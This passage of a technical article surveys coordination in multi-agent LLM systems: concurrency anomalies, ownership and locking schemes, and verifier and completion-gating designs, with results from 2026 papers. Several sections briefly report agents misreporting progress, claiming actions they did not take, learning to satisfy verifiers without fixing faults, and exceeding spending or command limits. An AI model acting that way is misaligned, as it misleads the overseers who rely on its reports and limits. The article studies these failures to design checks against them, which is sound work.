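A more recent concern is that models reason less well while producing structured output. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems and found lower average accuracy in all six. Most of the loss came from asking for a format rather than from constrained decoding. Three of the newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without constrained decoding.

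*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this, because Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard maths problems when it had to answer in JSON. But the schema was unusually demanding, since it asked for the known values, the approach and a verification of every step, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit the length limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without the schema. The stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

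Both papers found that a model recovers most of the lost accuracy if it reasons in free text first and fills in the form afterwards. The shop's planner should therefore work out the assignment before it writes the handoff, and the form should include only the fields that the coder or the program will use.

### Lost information and well-formed mistakes

A short form can also leave out something important. In HyperAgent, one of the systems in MAST, the planner sends other agents messages with two fields, Context and Request. In two of the traces that Cemri and colleagues published, the agent that searches the code worked out a possible fix for a bug but sent the planner only the relevant code. Neither field was meant for an unexpected discovery. A `notes` field like the one in the shop's schema gives agents a place to report such discoveries, but it also lets unchecked text back in.

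Restrictions on how information may be used are especially easy to lose. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had agents summarise conversations that contained both useful facts and restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well each was preserved, with 1 meaning fully preserved. When GPT-5-mini was limited to 25 words, the score for restrictions fell from 0.95 to 0.69, while the score for facts stayed above 0.99. When a restriction was lost, the next agent could not tell that one had applied.

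A typed field listing the permitted audiences for each fact, which the researchers filled in from the correct answers, almost eliminated leaks. Neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked anything in 48 tests each. When the researchers reversed the field's contents but kept its format, the models leaked in 44 and 38 of the 48 tests respectively, about as often as with no restriction.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of result "wrong answer, valid schema". It can be worse than a malformed message, which at least produces an error. In a working system, an agent would have to fill in the audience field and would sometimes get it wrong. Wang and colleagues counted two or three leaks in 48 tests when 5% of the audience labels were wrong, and 11 to 15 when 30% were wrong, all in messages that would have passed a check of form and type.

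## Single-writer state and other ways to manage shared data

A message can have the right form and be true when an agent reads it, but be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Coder B saved an old copy of the pricing file over Coder A's correction, and both copies would have passed a check of form and type. Preventing this timing error means controlling who may change shared data and when.

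### Three timing errors

Database researchers have studied errors of this kind for decades and call them anomalies. Three of them could happen in the shop as follows.

| Minute | Stale read | Lost update | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coder B reads the pricing file, which stores prices in pounds. | Both coders read version 5 of the pricing file. | Both coders see that card and PayPal payments are on. |
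| 1 | Coder A finds no checkout page that uses the prices and changes them to pence. | Coder A corrects a rounding error and saves version 6. | Coder A turns card payments off for repairs, since PayPal is on. |
| 3 | Coder B saves a new checkout page that expects pounds. | Coder B adds a discount to its copy of version 5 and saves it as version 7. | Coder B turns PayPal off for repairs, since it saw that cards were on. |
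| Result | A £20 shirt costs £2,000. | The rounding correction is gone. | Nobody can pay. |

In a stale read, an agent acts on data that has changed since the agent read it. In a lost update, two agents start from the same version, and the second to save overwrites the first one's change. In write skew, two agents rely on the same data but change different parts of it. Together the changes break a rule that each would have respected alone, such as the rule that at least one payment method must work.

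These errors produce no warning. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that an agent does not notice when another agent has changed the files it relies on.

### Long gaps between reading and writing

An ordinary program usually reads a value and writes a new one within milliseconds, whereas an agent may think for seconds or minutes in between. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this delay makes old database problems common in multi-agent systems. Suppose other agents change the pricing file at random, once every ten minutes on average. A program that writes five milliseconds after reading the file has about a 1 in 120,000 chance that the file changes in between. For an agent that thinks for three minutes, the chance is about 26%.

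*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents search whole repositories before they change anything, so more of what they have read can go out of date. That information stays unchanged in an agent's record, and the model treats the old value as current until something prompts it to look again.

Thinking harder doesn't help if the agent can't see the change. Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if at least one action is valid in every situation that fits what it has seen. If k situations look the same to the agent and each needs a different action, no method can guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

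Heng tested this by asking GPT-6 Sol to name the current version of a shared setting from a log of 60 changes. It got all 40 tasks right with the full log, but only 12 to 17 with the last change hidden, even with more reasoning or a second agent as reviewer. This result follows from the theorem. A follow-up with Claude Haiku 5.5 shows more about how agents fail. In 76 of 80 tasks, Haiku named the version from just before the hidden change. An agent that assumes no later change has occurred will not notice a stale read.

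The limit is less severe when an agent is allowed to wait, because it can read the data again if it is unsure. But the new reading can also become outdated immediately, so a reliable check has to happen at the moment of writing.

### Serializability

Lyu and colleagues recorded an anomaly on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary", a test copy of one of the services that would later receive a little live traffic.

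1. Agent A lists the services and finds three to repair.
2. Agent B reads which version one of them is running, and it is still the bad one.
3. Agent B creates the canary with that version.
4. Agent A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary was still running the bad version. Agent A's final check listed the canary, but the agent decided it wasn't part of the incident.

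The canary would have been fine if either agent had finished before the other started. Agent B would have copied the repaired version if it had gone second, and Agent A would have found a fourth service to repair if it had. A run is serializable if everything the agents read, and the data they leave behind, match what would have happened had they worked one after another in some order. Neither the cluster run nor any of the shop's three timelines is serializable. In the shop, for example, a coder who started second would have seen that only one payment method was on.

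Serializability concerns only timing, so if Coder B would write a negative price when working alone, it can still write that price in a serializable run.

### The single-writer rule

Under the single-writer rule, only one agent or process has permission to change a given piece of shared state. The others can read it and request changes. If only Coder A may change the pricing file, Coder B can't save an old copy over it.

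The rule is less effective against the other two anomalies. In the stale-read timeline, only Coder A changed the pricing file and only Coder B changed the checkout page. In the write-skew timeline, each payment setting also had only one writer.

Suppose a company caps spending at $100,000 and has spent $60,000. Two agents each read this figure, calculate that another $30,000 would bring the total to $90,000, and each spend $30,000. If each agent then writes the new total, the ledger shows $90,000 although the company has spent $120,000. If each adds an entry instead, the ledger correctly shows $120,000, but the company has still exceeded its cap.

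Now suppose that one program owns the ledger and approves every payment:

1. The first agent asks to spend $30,000. The program adds this to its total of $60,000, gets $90,000, and approves.
2. The second agent asks to spend $30,000. The program adds this to $90,000, gets $120,000, and refuses.

The program must do the arithmetic itself. Even as the ledger's only writer, it would lose an update if it accepted the instruction "set the total to $90,000" from both agents. It must also finish checking and recording each request before starting the next.

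### Who owns the total

Giving each agent its own ledger doesn't protect the cap, even though it seems to satisfy the rule because each ledger has one writer.

| Step | First agent's ledger | Second agent's ledger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents read both ledgers | $35,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| The first agent adds $30,000 | $65,000 | $25,000 | $90,000 |
| The second agent adds $30,000, relying on its earlier reading | $65,000 | $55,000 | $120,000 |

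This is write skew. Whether spending stays under the cap depends on the sum of the two ledgers, which no single writer controls. A single writer therefore has to control everything that affects this check: both ledgers, any payments approved but not yet made, and the cap itself, in case somebody lowers it. An agent can still overspend if it has a company card that bypasses the program.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses a similar budget to explain invariants, statements that must always be true of the shared data. An invariant is local if all the data it depends on belongs to one agent, and cross-cutting if it involves the data of two or more. The agent's own part of the system can enforce a local invariant, but a cross-cutting one needs an enforcer with access to all the relevant data. A designer can find gaps in enforcement by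 writing down each invariant, listing the data it depends on, and checking who may change that data.

Heng recommends naming an owner for every constraint that spans several agents, and tested this on a team with a planner, an executor and a verifier. The team was allowed 20 commands in total. It exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. When a program owned the count and blocked the 21st command, the team never exceeded the limit.

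The last result is true by construction, and five runs per version is very few. The more interesting result is that agents overspent even when they could see the count, though the cause may have been disobedience rather than bad timing.

Heng also tried dividing the limit into a quota for each agent, and again no run exceeded the limit. Quotas need no central ledger, but one agent can't use money left in another's quota. If the company split its remaining $40,000 equally between two agents, neither could make a $30,000 purchase, although the company could afford one.

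### The alternatives and their costs

| Method | How it works | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided ownership | Each agent may change only its own files or records. | Stale reads and write skew | Someone has to know in advance who will need what. |
| Locks | An agent reserves data before using it, and others wait. | Two agents each wait for data the other has reserved. | Agents stand idle while another thinks. |
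| Optimistic checks | Agents work freely, and a program rejects a save if the data behind it has changed. | The program doesn't know everything the agent relied on. | A rejected agent repeats its work. |
| Separate copies | Each agent works on its own copy, and a later step merges them. | The changes merge without a conflict but don't work together. | Someone has to merge and test. |
| Adjudicator | Agents propose changes, and one program checks them against rules before making them. | Nobody wrote the necessary rule. | Every change goes through one queue. |

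Divided ownership is the simplest way to manage shared data. The agents in most of Anthropic's later swarms adopted it themselves by keeping to their own files. It works when agents need little of each other's data.

Locks work poorly when agents are slow. If Coder A locks the pricing file and takes five minutes to produce an edit, Coder B may have to wait the full five minutes. Smaller locks help, since locking one function leaves the rest of the file free, but the program then has more locks to track.

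An optimistic check that compares only the version of the file being saved prevents lost updates but misses the other two anomalies. According to Heng, a serializable result requires the program to record the version of everything the agent relied on, then compare those versions and save the change in one indivisible step. For a language model, "everything" includes a price quote it read five turns earlier.

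Even a complete check cannot detect what happens after the save. In another of Heng's tests, something silently undid a change that a customer-service agent had made. Agents whose actions were checked only when they made a call scored 0.07 out of 1. When the program notified the agents of the reversal, they repeated the change in all 15 cases and scored 1.

An adjudicator applies the single-writer rule to all the shared data at once. In Sterling's design, each agent sees part of the data and proposes changes. The adjudicator, an ordinary program, reads all of the data, checks each proposal against a list of invariants, and makes or rejects the change, recording the reason. Sterling proves that if the data satisfies the invariants at the start, it will satisfy them after every change the program makes, whatever the agents propose. People can still override an invariant.

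Sterling gives an example from an Arizona health programme that pays for detailed drug tests. The programme covers up to three tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, but at most one every seven days after a relapse. Suppose a patient takes a test on 23 March and relapses, and the clinic orders another on 26 March. A billing agent that still has the patient recorded as abstinent would expect the programme to pay, but an adjudicator with the current status would refuse the claim. Sterling compares this to write skew, though it looks more like a stale read.

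The proof covers only the rules on the list. A checkout page that expects pounds would pass the adjudicator unless a rule required the page and the pricing file to use the same unit.

### CoAgent

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to let agents work at the same time without discarding so much of their work. It is a program between the agents and their tools, and it follows five rules:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order.
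2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent returns the value that belongs to the agent's place in the order, leaving out changes by agents that come later.
3. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. The later agent decides whether this matters and repairs only the affected work.
4. If changes to the same data arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and applies them in the right one.
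5. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until all the earlier agents have finished.

The notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If each responded to the other's changes, they would keep halving the numbers forever.

In the cluster example, CoAgent notified Agent B of the repair, and Agent B corrected the canary's version without redoing anything else. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents took turns.

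Lyu and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of ten pairs of tasks, half from simulated office work and half from cluster maintenance. They wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials ended correctly. |
| Locks | 1.04× | Agents blocked each other 0.81 times per trial. |
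| Optimistic checks | 0.93× | Agents had to start again 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens. |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | Agents misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 trials and used 1.15 times as many tokens. |

These figures come from pairs of agents that were almost certain to conflict. Where conflicts are rare, optimistic checks would add much less overhead, and agents without coordination would fail much less often. All the agents also ran on one inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

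CoAgent's results are provably serializable if each agent can succeed alone, every tool correctly declares what it reads and changes, and an agent that receives a notice correctly works out what to repair. The last condition makes CoAgent's guarantee weaker than a lock's, which holds whatever the model writes. Requiring declared tools also prevents agents from using an ordinary command line. Lyu and colleagues added an agent that builds tools on request. Over 71 maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools, 12 of which change data and can undo their effects.

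### S-Bus

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) combines the single-writer rule with optimistic checks. The shared data is split into pieces of text called shards, and each shard can be changed by only one agent at a time. A server records which version of each shard an agent fetches. When the agent tries to save a change, the server rejects it if any other shard the agent fetched has since changed. The agent must then fetch the new version and try again.

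For example, one agent writes a script after reading that the project uses PostgreSQL, and another agent switches the project to SQLite. The S-Bus server rejects the script, which would otherwise enter the project with instructions for the wrong database, and the first agent rewrites it.

Khan had four agents design a data pipeline together, each in charge of one component. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another component, compared with none of the 638 accepted saves with it on. The zero shows that the program works as designed, and the rate without checks was high partly because all four agents wrote at once. The drawback was frequent rejections, about 15 per run alongside about 16 accepted saves. Khan didn't measure whether the outdated saves made the designs worse.

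S-Bus has three limits that Khan reports plainly:

- In a single step, the server recorded only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared data. The agents took the rest from earlier conversation. Keeping the record for a whole session covers more, but Khan estimates that it still includes less than 70% of what agents really used.
- When each agent had its own shard, the check made no difference to quality. A judging model found all 600 results coherent, half of them produced with the check and half without.
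- When four agents wrote to the same shard, the check did harm. All 90 results contradicted themselves, compared with 77 of 90 without it, because retrying allowed more of the agents' conflicting proposals into the text.

Nobody compared the judging model's quality verdicts with human ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The explanation for the harm is still convincing. If one agent sets a portfolio's equity share at 65% and another then sets it at 60%, saving both changes in an orderly way doesn't settle which is right.

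Khan also connected the agents to two ordinary databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, and neither accepted an outdated save, so a team that already has a database may not need a new system to prevent lost updates. The main advantage of S-Bus is convenience, since it works out what an agent has read without the agent declaring it.

### Separate copies of a codebase

For code, developers usually give each agent a separate copy through Git, the standard tool for tracking versions. A Git "worktree" is a folder with its own working files and line of changes, linked to a shared history. Agents don't see each other's unfinished edits until a merge.

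*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents CAID, a system built around this idea. A manager agent works out which parts of a program depend on which, then assigns "engineer" agents the parts that are ready to work on. Each engineer works in its own worktree and tests its code before submitting it. The manager then merges the code into the main version. If a submission conflicts with the main version, the engineer that submitted it fetches the latest version and resolves the conflict.

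One study compared CAID with a single agent and with a team that shared one folder, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested them on PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and Commit0-Lite, where they write Python libraries from scratch.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team in one folder | Team with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
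| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Yang and colleagues accurately reproduce the PaperBench figures and use them as evidence that concurrency controls matter. They call the 55.5% team "unisolated" but don't mention that its manager assigned separate files and warned the engineers not to interfere with each other. The comparison is therefore between a control and an instruction, which if anything makes it more useful. They also omit Commit0-Lite, where separate copies helped too, but the team sharing one folder did better than the single agent instead of worse, as it had on PaperBench.

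The gain on Commit0-Lite is only three points, and other factors mattered more in individual cases. On one library, CAID passed 8.7% of the tests in one run and 34.3% in another, mainly because only the manager in the second run assigned a file that much of the library depended on. CAID also took longer than a single agent on both PaperBench and Commit0-Lite, and cost about twice as much on the first and over four times as much on the second.

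Git reports a conflict when two agents change the same lines. It would not detect the shop's stale read, because the pricing file and the checkout page are separate files and would merge without conflict. Tests of the merged code might catch the error. Some state can't be copied and merged back later, such as a live cluster, as Lyu and colleagues point out, or money that has left a bank account.

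### Whether concurrency explains coordination failures

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that many failures blamed on coordination are really concurrency problems. Besides CAID, they cite four systems or benchmarks:

- CodeR resolved 22% of software issues with a graph of which tasks depended on which, and 10% without it.
- MegaAgent finished a job in 800 seconds when groups of agents worked in parallel, and in 4,505 seconds when they didn't.
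- In Silo-Bench, agents that submitted too early or failed to agree accounted for 67.1% of failures.
- SagaLLM, which can reverse earlier steps when a later one fails, adjusted plans correctly where ordinary planners failed.

These results are weaker evidence than CAID's. A task graph may help agents plan as well as prevent conflicts between them. MegaAgent's result shows that parallel work is faster but doesn't show that it causes errors. An agent in Silo-Bench might submit too early because another agent's work hadn't arrived, or because it misjudged when to stop.

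They also attribute MAST's whole coordination category to stale reads and inconsistent data, but the individual failure modes don't support this. Reasoning–action mismatch, task derailment and failing to ask for clarification make up about 85% of the category in the later version of MAST, and none of them requires two agents to share data that either can change. In several of the systems, including ChatDev, agents mostly take turns, so little can change while one of them is working.

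Concurrency could plausibly explain some of the rest. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that starts on a plan just before another agent's correction arrives. In a trace, this might look as if the first agent ignored the other's input, which is one of the category's rarer failure modes.

Khan also cites the MAST paper as finding that "consistency errors" cause 23–31% of failures in the agent framework LangGraph, but none of MAST's 14 failure modes has that name. Stale reads might be recorded under other labels, such as derailment. MAST's labels don't record which version of the data each agent read, so somebody would have to check the traces to find stale reads.

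## Verifier steps and the decision that work is finished

Even if the shop's coders keep to their own files, read only current data and send well-formed messages, Coder B could still write a checkout that charges a negative price. Catching that mistake requires a verifier, which is a step that accepts or rejects the result and is separate from the work that produced it.

### Four properties of a verifier

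Four properties define a check: what it examines, the standard it applies, the evidence it uses, and its power to stop the work. Job titles such as "reviewer" and "tester" give little information about these properties.

| Property | The shop's original reviewer | A stronger verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The text of Coder B's change | The whole checkout, with the change merged in |
| Standard | Whether the code looks right | The owner's rules, such as no price below zero |
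| Evidence | The code and Coder B's description of it | Prices from several hundred test orders |
| Power | It writes comments. | The deployment tool refuses any version it hasn't accepted. |

A weakness in one property can make the others ineffective. The test orders would not expose the bug if every order cost more than its discount code was worth, and even perfect tests would not prevent failures if the coders could deploy without them.

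*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets four conditions that a step must meet to count as verification. The verdict has to come from a component other than the one that did the work, which rules out an agent rereading its own answer. A controlling program has to enforce the verdict, which wasn't the case for the shop's original reviewer. Each verifier has to check one level of the specification, so that a rejection shows where the fault began. Retries need a limit, after which the system declines to answer and reports the level that failed.

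### Gates, judges and guards

Afoud and Wu call a deterministic check a "gate" and a model's check, which is for questions that no rule settles, a "judge". A gate in this sense involves no human approval. Compilers, tests and a rule against negative prices are all gates. A gate takes almost no compute to run and returns the same result every time, but it misses any mistake that its rule doesn't describe.

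A "guard" in this sense is a limit on the agent's loop, such as a rule against running the same tool call twice. It doesn't check whether anything is correct.

Afoud and Wu tested gates and guards together on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using questions that required it to find and connect four facts. A plain agent answered none of them in ten runs. It ran out of steps in five, and in the other five, which had no step limit, it kept calling the same tool until the model's provider cut it off. An agent with both gates and guards answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. But the ten runs covered only five questions, and the guard against repeated calls might have prevented the endless loops without the gates. Afoud and Wu plan to test the two separately.

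The judges added little. Gates rejected 24 results, and in eight cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. The judges that reviewed the agent's answers rejected three, and one of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. Another judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, mostly because they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do. All the judges ran on the same small model as the agent, and Afoud and Wu suspect that they missed the same kinds of errors.

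In the one case that a judge corrected, the agent had submitted an unfilled placeholder as its answer. The placeholder had passed all seven answer gates, but three lines of code were enough to add a gate to block it. Afoud and Wu recommend running a judge during development and, where possible, adding a gate for each mistake it repeatedly catches.

### The chess program

Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed ChatDev's review although it accepted illegal moves. A compiler can't catch this fault, because code that lets a bishop move like a rook is still valid. A reviewer who only reads the program could easily miss it too.

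Yet a chess game is one of the easier programs to verify, since the rules of chess are public and exact. White has 20 legal first moves. A test program could try all 4,096 pairs of squares on the opening board and count the moves the game accepts. Any number other than 20 would reveal a fault. A count of 20 wouldn't prove the game correct, because castling and checkmate come later, but testing a few dozen known positions would cover much of the remaining rules.

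The example also shows why checking each sub-task is different from checking what the user asked for. Afoud and Wu borrow three levels from software engineering:

- **Unit:** the function that moves a bishop rejects a straight-line move.
- **Integration:** the board, the turn order and the rules about check work together.
- **Acceptance:** the finished program plays chess, as the user requested.

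Results can pass at the unit level and fail at a higher one. One of Afoud and Wu's questions asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a coast for England. The second step of the agent's four-step plan returned the wrong navigator, and the third built on that and returned James Cook. Both names appeared in the sources, so both answers passed at the unit level. An integration check could have detected that the third step expected a region and received a person, but Afoud and Wu had not built one yet.

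In the shop example, the reviewer might check Coder B's work against the planner's handoff. If the planner misread the owner's request and wrote that customers may combine codes, even a careful reviewer would approve the wrong feature. The acceptance check should therefore compare the work with the owner's original request.

### How much a verifier improves the accepted work

Suppose a share p of all results is correct, and a verifier accepts correct results at rate s and wrong ones at rate f. The share of accepted results that is correct is then:

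ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If p = 0.6, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, 60 of every 100 results are correct. The verifier accepts 54 of these and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 66 accepted results, or 82%, are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with other verifiers.

| Verification | Accepted, of 100 results | Correct share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% |
| One verifier (s = 0.9, f = 0.3) | 66 | 82% |
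| The same verifier, but it never rejects correct work (s = 1) | 72 | 83% |
| The same verifier, but it accepts less wrong work (f = 0.1) | 58 | 93% |
| Two verifiers with independent errors | 52 | 93% |
| Two verifiers with the same errors | 66 | 82% |

Two independent verifiers both accept a correct result with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 93% of the results that pass both are correct. Requiring both to accept also rejects 11 of the 60 correct results, compared with 6 for one verifier. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it changes no decisions and only uses more compute. Two verifiers that run on the same model and read the same transcript are probably closer to this case than to independence.

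Retries produce more accepted results, but the share of those results that are correct stays at 82%. If each attempt is independent, a new attempt has the same chance of being correct as the last one and is checked by the same verifier, so a result accepted on the third try is as trustworthy as one accepted on the first. With one attempt at each of 100 jobs, about 54 end in correct accepted work, 12 in wrong accepted work and 34 in no accepted work. With up to three attempts at each job, the figures are about 79, 17 and 4.

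Real retries are rarely independent. A useful comment can improve the next attempt, which may partly explain why ChatDev gained from its review loop. But an agent can also learn what satisfies the verifier without fixing the fault, and hard jobs are more likely to need retries. Both effects would push the correct share below 82%.

If a verifier never accepted wrong work, an agent could keep trying until it passed. In Jha and colleagues' study of IT outages, the best agent identified the cause in at least one run in 89% of scenarios, but in most runs in only 74%. The 89% figure would be the relevant one if there were a perfect check that was easy to run. But testing a diagnosis of an outage means changing a live system, so Jha and colleagues argue that agents have to be consistently right.

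### Who declares the work finished

A worker that decides for itself whether it has finished may stop too early or carry on too long. The alternative is for the worker to report that the task is done and for something else to decide whether to accept that report.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a working system of this kind. In the shop, a version with limited retries would work like this:

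1. Coder B submits a claim that the discount feature is finished, with the test results and a list of anything unresolved.
2. The verifier reads the claim, the evidence and the current task. It can't change the code.
3. If every condition for completion holds, the program marks the task as finished.
4. If a condition fails, or the verdict is missing or unclear, the task stays open and the program assigns somebody the next step.
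5. After three failed claims, the program stops the work and reports why.

Step 4 makes the system fail-closed. Nguyen and Tran's rule has 11 conditions, all of which must hold. They include strong enough evidence, a clear task owner, up-to-date success criteria and no active veto.

The verifier has read-only access because a verifier that repairs the work ends up checking its own repairs. If the shop's reviewer quietly fixed the negative price and then approved the change, the record would show that Coder B's work had passed. Nobody would learn about Coder B's mistake, and the repair would have had no independent check.

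A limit on steps or spending is still necessary as a backstop, but reaching it shows only that the agent has used up its allowance. A system that reports "finished" because it reached the limit is therefore making an error.

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to handle false claims of progress. It keeps two records, one of what the agent says it has done and another that only the controlling program can change. A validator checks whether the files that each stage should have produced exist. If any are missing, the agent gets a list of them and tries again. If files are still missing after a fixed number of retries, the system stops.

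StateGate was tested on a security audit with one hidden vulnerability. A competing set-up checked each stage but relied on the agent's own report of what it had done within the stage. It produced 25,232 readable source files, analysed 19 of them and missed the vulnerability. StateGate produced 178 files, analysed them all and found it. The result illustrates why an agent's report is poor evidence, but it comes from only one task, and there was no test of which part of StateGate's design made the difference.

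Their claim that such checks guarantee full compliance holds only if the checks never go wrong. The proof gives a compliance rate of (1 − δ)ᵐ for m checks that each go wrong with probability δ, so ten checks that each go wrong 1% of the time give about 90%. Even a correct file count doesn't measure whether the agent understood the files.

### What 1,800 verdicts from one operator show

Nguyen and Tran's case study, published in May 2026, reports that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in success. This is the share of successful events, not the share of tasks that the system completed correctly, because one task can produce several events. For example, a claim that the verifier blocks and later accepts adds two events, one for the block and one for the acceptance.

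Also, only 17 of the events came from production, and the rest were synthetic or otherwise outside it. A single high-volume source produced 1,762 events. The published counts imply that nine of the 17 production events succeeded and the verifier blocked the other eight. The records give only a generic reason for the blocks, so it is unknown whether they were correct. The 99.5% is therefore very weak evidence of how the system handles real work.

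Verification coverage is equally uncertain. Only 11 of the 69 task identifiers in the production records have a verification event. All four production tasks that the system marked as complete had one, which is consistent with the rule that no task finishes without a check.

Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that one operator's system can show that this kind of admission step can be built and that it leaves records others can inspect, but can't show that the step improved the work without a comparison system that lacks it. They also ran a second checker that could advise but not block anything. That restriction was sensible, since only two of the 518 cases it flagged as risky deserved the flag.

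### What the verifier can see

A verifier with a sound standard can still fail if it sees the wrong evidence. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested verifier steps on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents change airline and shop records under a written policy. Agents on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it handled 90 tasks under four conditions:

- no verification
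- a model that checked each change and recorded its objections, but let the change go ahead
- the same check with up to two rounds of correction, after which the last draft went ahead
- the same check and corrections, but with a final rejection that blocked the change and ended the conversation

Without verification, agents made a change the policy forbade in 11.1% of conversations. No verifier step produced a statistically significant reduction in this rate. In the shop tasks with GPT-4.1, the strictest condition seemed to do harm. It turned 17 outcomes from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

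Im traced two of the failures to the verifier receiving an incomplete record of the conversation. To save space, the program gave it only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one case, a customer wanted to change an order, which the policy allowed while the order was pending. The word "pending" appeared around character 950 of a database result, past the cutoff. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because the order's status "is not confirmed by the conversation", and the system gave up. In the other case, the summary given to the verifier left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Im didn't measure how many other failures had the same cause.

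The opposite mistake is to trust evidence that the worker can fabricate. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write verifiers for existing benchmarks. In one banking task, the agent had to record that it had checked a customer's identity. A verifier from an ordinary coding agent accepted a run with no such record because the conversation mentioned a date of birth. The Veritas verifier required a database entry and rejected the run. Zhang and colleagues instruct their system to prefer the database state over the conversation whenever both bear on a requirement, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

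### How often verifiers accept wrong work

Im also compared the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final records against a correct answer, with verdicts from GPT-4.1 mini, which judged each conversation afterwards from a transcript. The transcript left out parts of long tool results and long conversations. When GPT-4.1 mini judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of the 2,160 conversations.

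Nearly all the disagreement came from failed runs. The judge accepted 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the benchmark (92.3%) and rejected 17 of the 1,153 that passed (1.5%), so in the formula above, f is 0.92 and s is 0.99. By the benchmark's standard, about 53% of all runs were correct, compared with 55% of the runs the judge accepted, so the judge had almost no value as a filter.

Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The table shows how different evaluators handled these and the 55 conversations in which the agent did everything right. This time, the models read every conversation in full.

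| Evaluator | Forbidden changes accepted, of 11 | Fully correct runs rejected, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 0 | 2 |

A stronger model caught more of the forbidden changes. Given the policy document, it caught all of them but also rejected most of the good work. The simple rule in the bottom row did best in this table. It compares whether the task called for any change to the records with whether one took place.

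The rule has an advantage because someone had already labelled which tasks called for a change. It also does not check the content of a change. Human reviewers found 25 conversations in which the agent was right to make a change but got its details or timing wrong, and the rule accepted all of them. For a refund desk, a reasonable design would use the rule to block changes that should never happen and a separate check for refund amounts.

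Benchmark scoring is also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues audited official verifiers by taking a correct solution, removing a step, altering a value or damaging an output file, and submitting the result. They then checked by hand any damaged version that passed, since some damage turned out to be harmless.

| Benchmark | Wrong work that passed | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (tau2-bench), airline and banking | A run with a missing step or a slightly wrong value | 33 of 146 |
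| DeepSWE | The correct code change with one block removed | 36 of 106 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Incomplete or corrupted output | 6 of 33 |
| TB-Science | Incomplete or corrupted output | 3 of 39 |

On another 23 airline tasks, an agent that did nothing received full marks, because the correct outcome left the database unchanged and the scoring checked only that. Im used the same benchmark's airline tasks, so the benchmark scores in that study are an imperfect measure of correctness. They still matched the human labels much more often than the judge did (77% versus 50%).

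Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, has some surprisingly basic errors in its checks. One official evaluator gave full marks to a data-processing job that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". Experts wrote these checks with time to think, so an agent team's improvised tests are unlikely to be better. The audit doesn't show how often real agents produce work with these faults, because the researchers created most of the faulty work themselves.

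Verifiers written by models tended to make the opposite error, rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 89% of the damaged work that the official tests also rejected, but accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. If 60% of submissions were correct, about 86% of the accepted ones would be, slightly better than with the example verifier above. Rejecting more than half of the correct work may be tolerable when generating training data, where it is easy to try again, but it is less acceptable when a customer is waiting for a refund.

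### What happens after a rejection

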